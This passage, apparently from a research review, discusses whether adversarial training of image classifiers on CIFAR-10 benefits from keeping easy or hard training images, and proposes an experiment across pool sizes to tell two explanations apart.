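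Discarding half of a large pool, by contrast, does little harm. With the number of attacks held fixed, going from a million generated images to 500,000 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, though going down to 200,000 lowered it by 3.4. But discarding images saves no time unless the number of attacks also falls, and fewer attacks reduce accuracy here because the network is still improving when training ends. Selection is then useful if it finds images that raise robust accuracy more per attack than random ones do.

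Pruning by difficulty changes both the number of images and the mix of easy and hard ones. Removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 also removes 10,000 distinct images and, if the number of epochs stays the same, a fifth of the attacks. Comparing the pruned set with a random subset of the same size keeps the number of images and attacks equal, so any difference comes from the mix. Comparing it with the full dataset combines all three effects. Although having fewer images generally lowers robust accuracy, accuracy can still rise if the benefit of a better mix outweighs the loss of data, as apparently happened when Lee and colleagues removed hard images late in training.

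### Does adversarial training behave as if data were scarce?

Whether to keep easy or hard images may depend on the size of the initial dataset. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) developed a theory of pruning for ordinary training and found that it is better to keep the easy examples when data are scarce and the hard ones when data are plentiful. Its argument for pruning starts from scaling laws, which describe how slowly performance improves as data are added. This slow improvement suggests that many examples in a large dataset are redundant.

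An informal explanation is that easy examples show roughly where each class lies, while hard ones show exactly where the boundary between classes should go. A network with little data has to learn the rough layout first. If it sees only unusual examples near the boundary, it may badly misplace that boundary. Once it has learned the layout, another typical example adds almost nothing, so hard examples become more useful.

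Adversarial training needs more examples than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy, so a dataset large enough for ordinary training could be too small for adversarial training. If the rule of keeping easy examples when data is scarce carries over, keeping the easy images should work better on CIFAR-10. This is an inference, since none of the studies covered here tested the rule in adversarial training at several dataset sizes.

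Several results fit this explanation. In the 10,000-image experiments of Lee and colleagues, easy images were far more useful than hard ones only in adversarial training. The advantage of removing hard images also shrank as the attack got weaker, which makes sense if a weaker attack needs less data. EasyCore's good results with small subsets and the large gain from SVHN's easier extra images are also consistent with it.

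The evidence from large pools is weaker. When choosing from a million images, Ghosh and colleagues did well by favouring those near the boundary, as the rule predicts for plentiful data. But more than half of their best CIFAR-10 subset was random, and they did not compare it with a subset of easy images. To make their million-image set, Wang and colleagues kept the 20% of their generated images that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They did not filter their larger sets, and they did not test whether the filtering helped.

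A rival explanation for the CIFAR-10 results is that the attack destroys the evidence for a hard image's class, which would make the image harmful however much other data the network has. The memorisation experiments of Lee and colleagues support this view. Test robustness began to fall just after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, when the network also began to fit the hardest training images under attack. Accuracy on the easiest training images hardly changed. The altered images that Bartoldson and colleagues found would have the same effect. Hard images should become useful in a large enough dataset if data scarcity is the problem, but stay harmful at any size if the attack makes them unlearnable.

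### An experiment that could settle it

Pruning curves at several dataset sizes could distinguish these explanations. Lee and colleagues removed between 0% and 35% of the easiest or hardest images, but only from CIFAR-10 at its normal size. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues used random subsets of many sizes but did not separate easy images from hard ones.

A suitable experiment would start with pools of, say, 25,000, 50,000, 200,000, 1 million and 5 million images. It would keep 20%, 50% or 80% of each pool, choosing the easiest images, the hardest or a random selection. Every run would compute the same number of attacks, with a learning-rate schedule to match, so that differences in robustness under AutoAttack would reflect the images themselves. A second version would also count the compute used for scoring towards the total, to show whether selection is still worthwhile.

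If scarcity explains the results, easy subsets should work better in small pools and hard subsets in large ones, and the pool size at which hard subsets start to do better should increase with ε. If hard images are unlearnable under attack, the hardest subsets should do worse in every pool. Both effects could also occur together, with moderately hard images becoming useful as the pool grows while the hardest remain harmful.

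A well-equipped group could run this experiment. Three repeats of each combination make 135 runs. If each run attacks 20 million images and trains a network with 53 million weights, the compute formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a total of about 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations, excluding scoring and testing. Their most robust network took slightly more.
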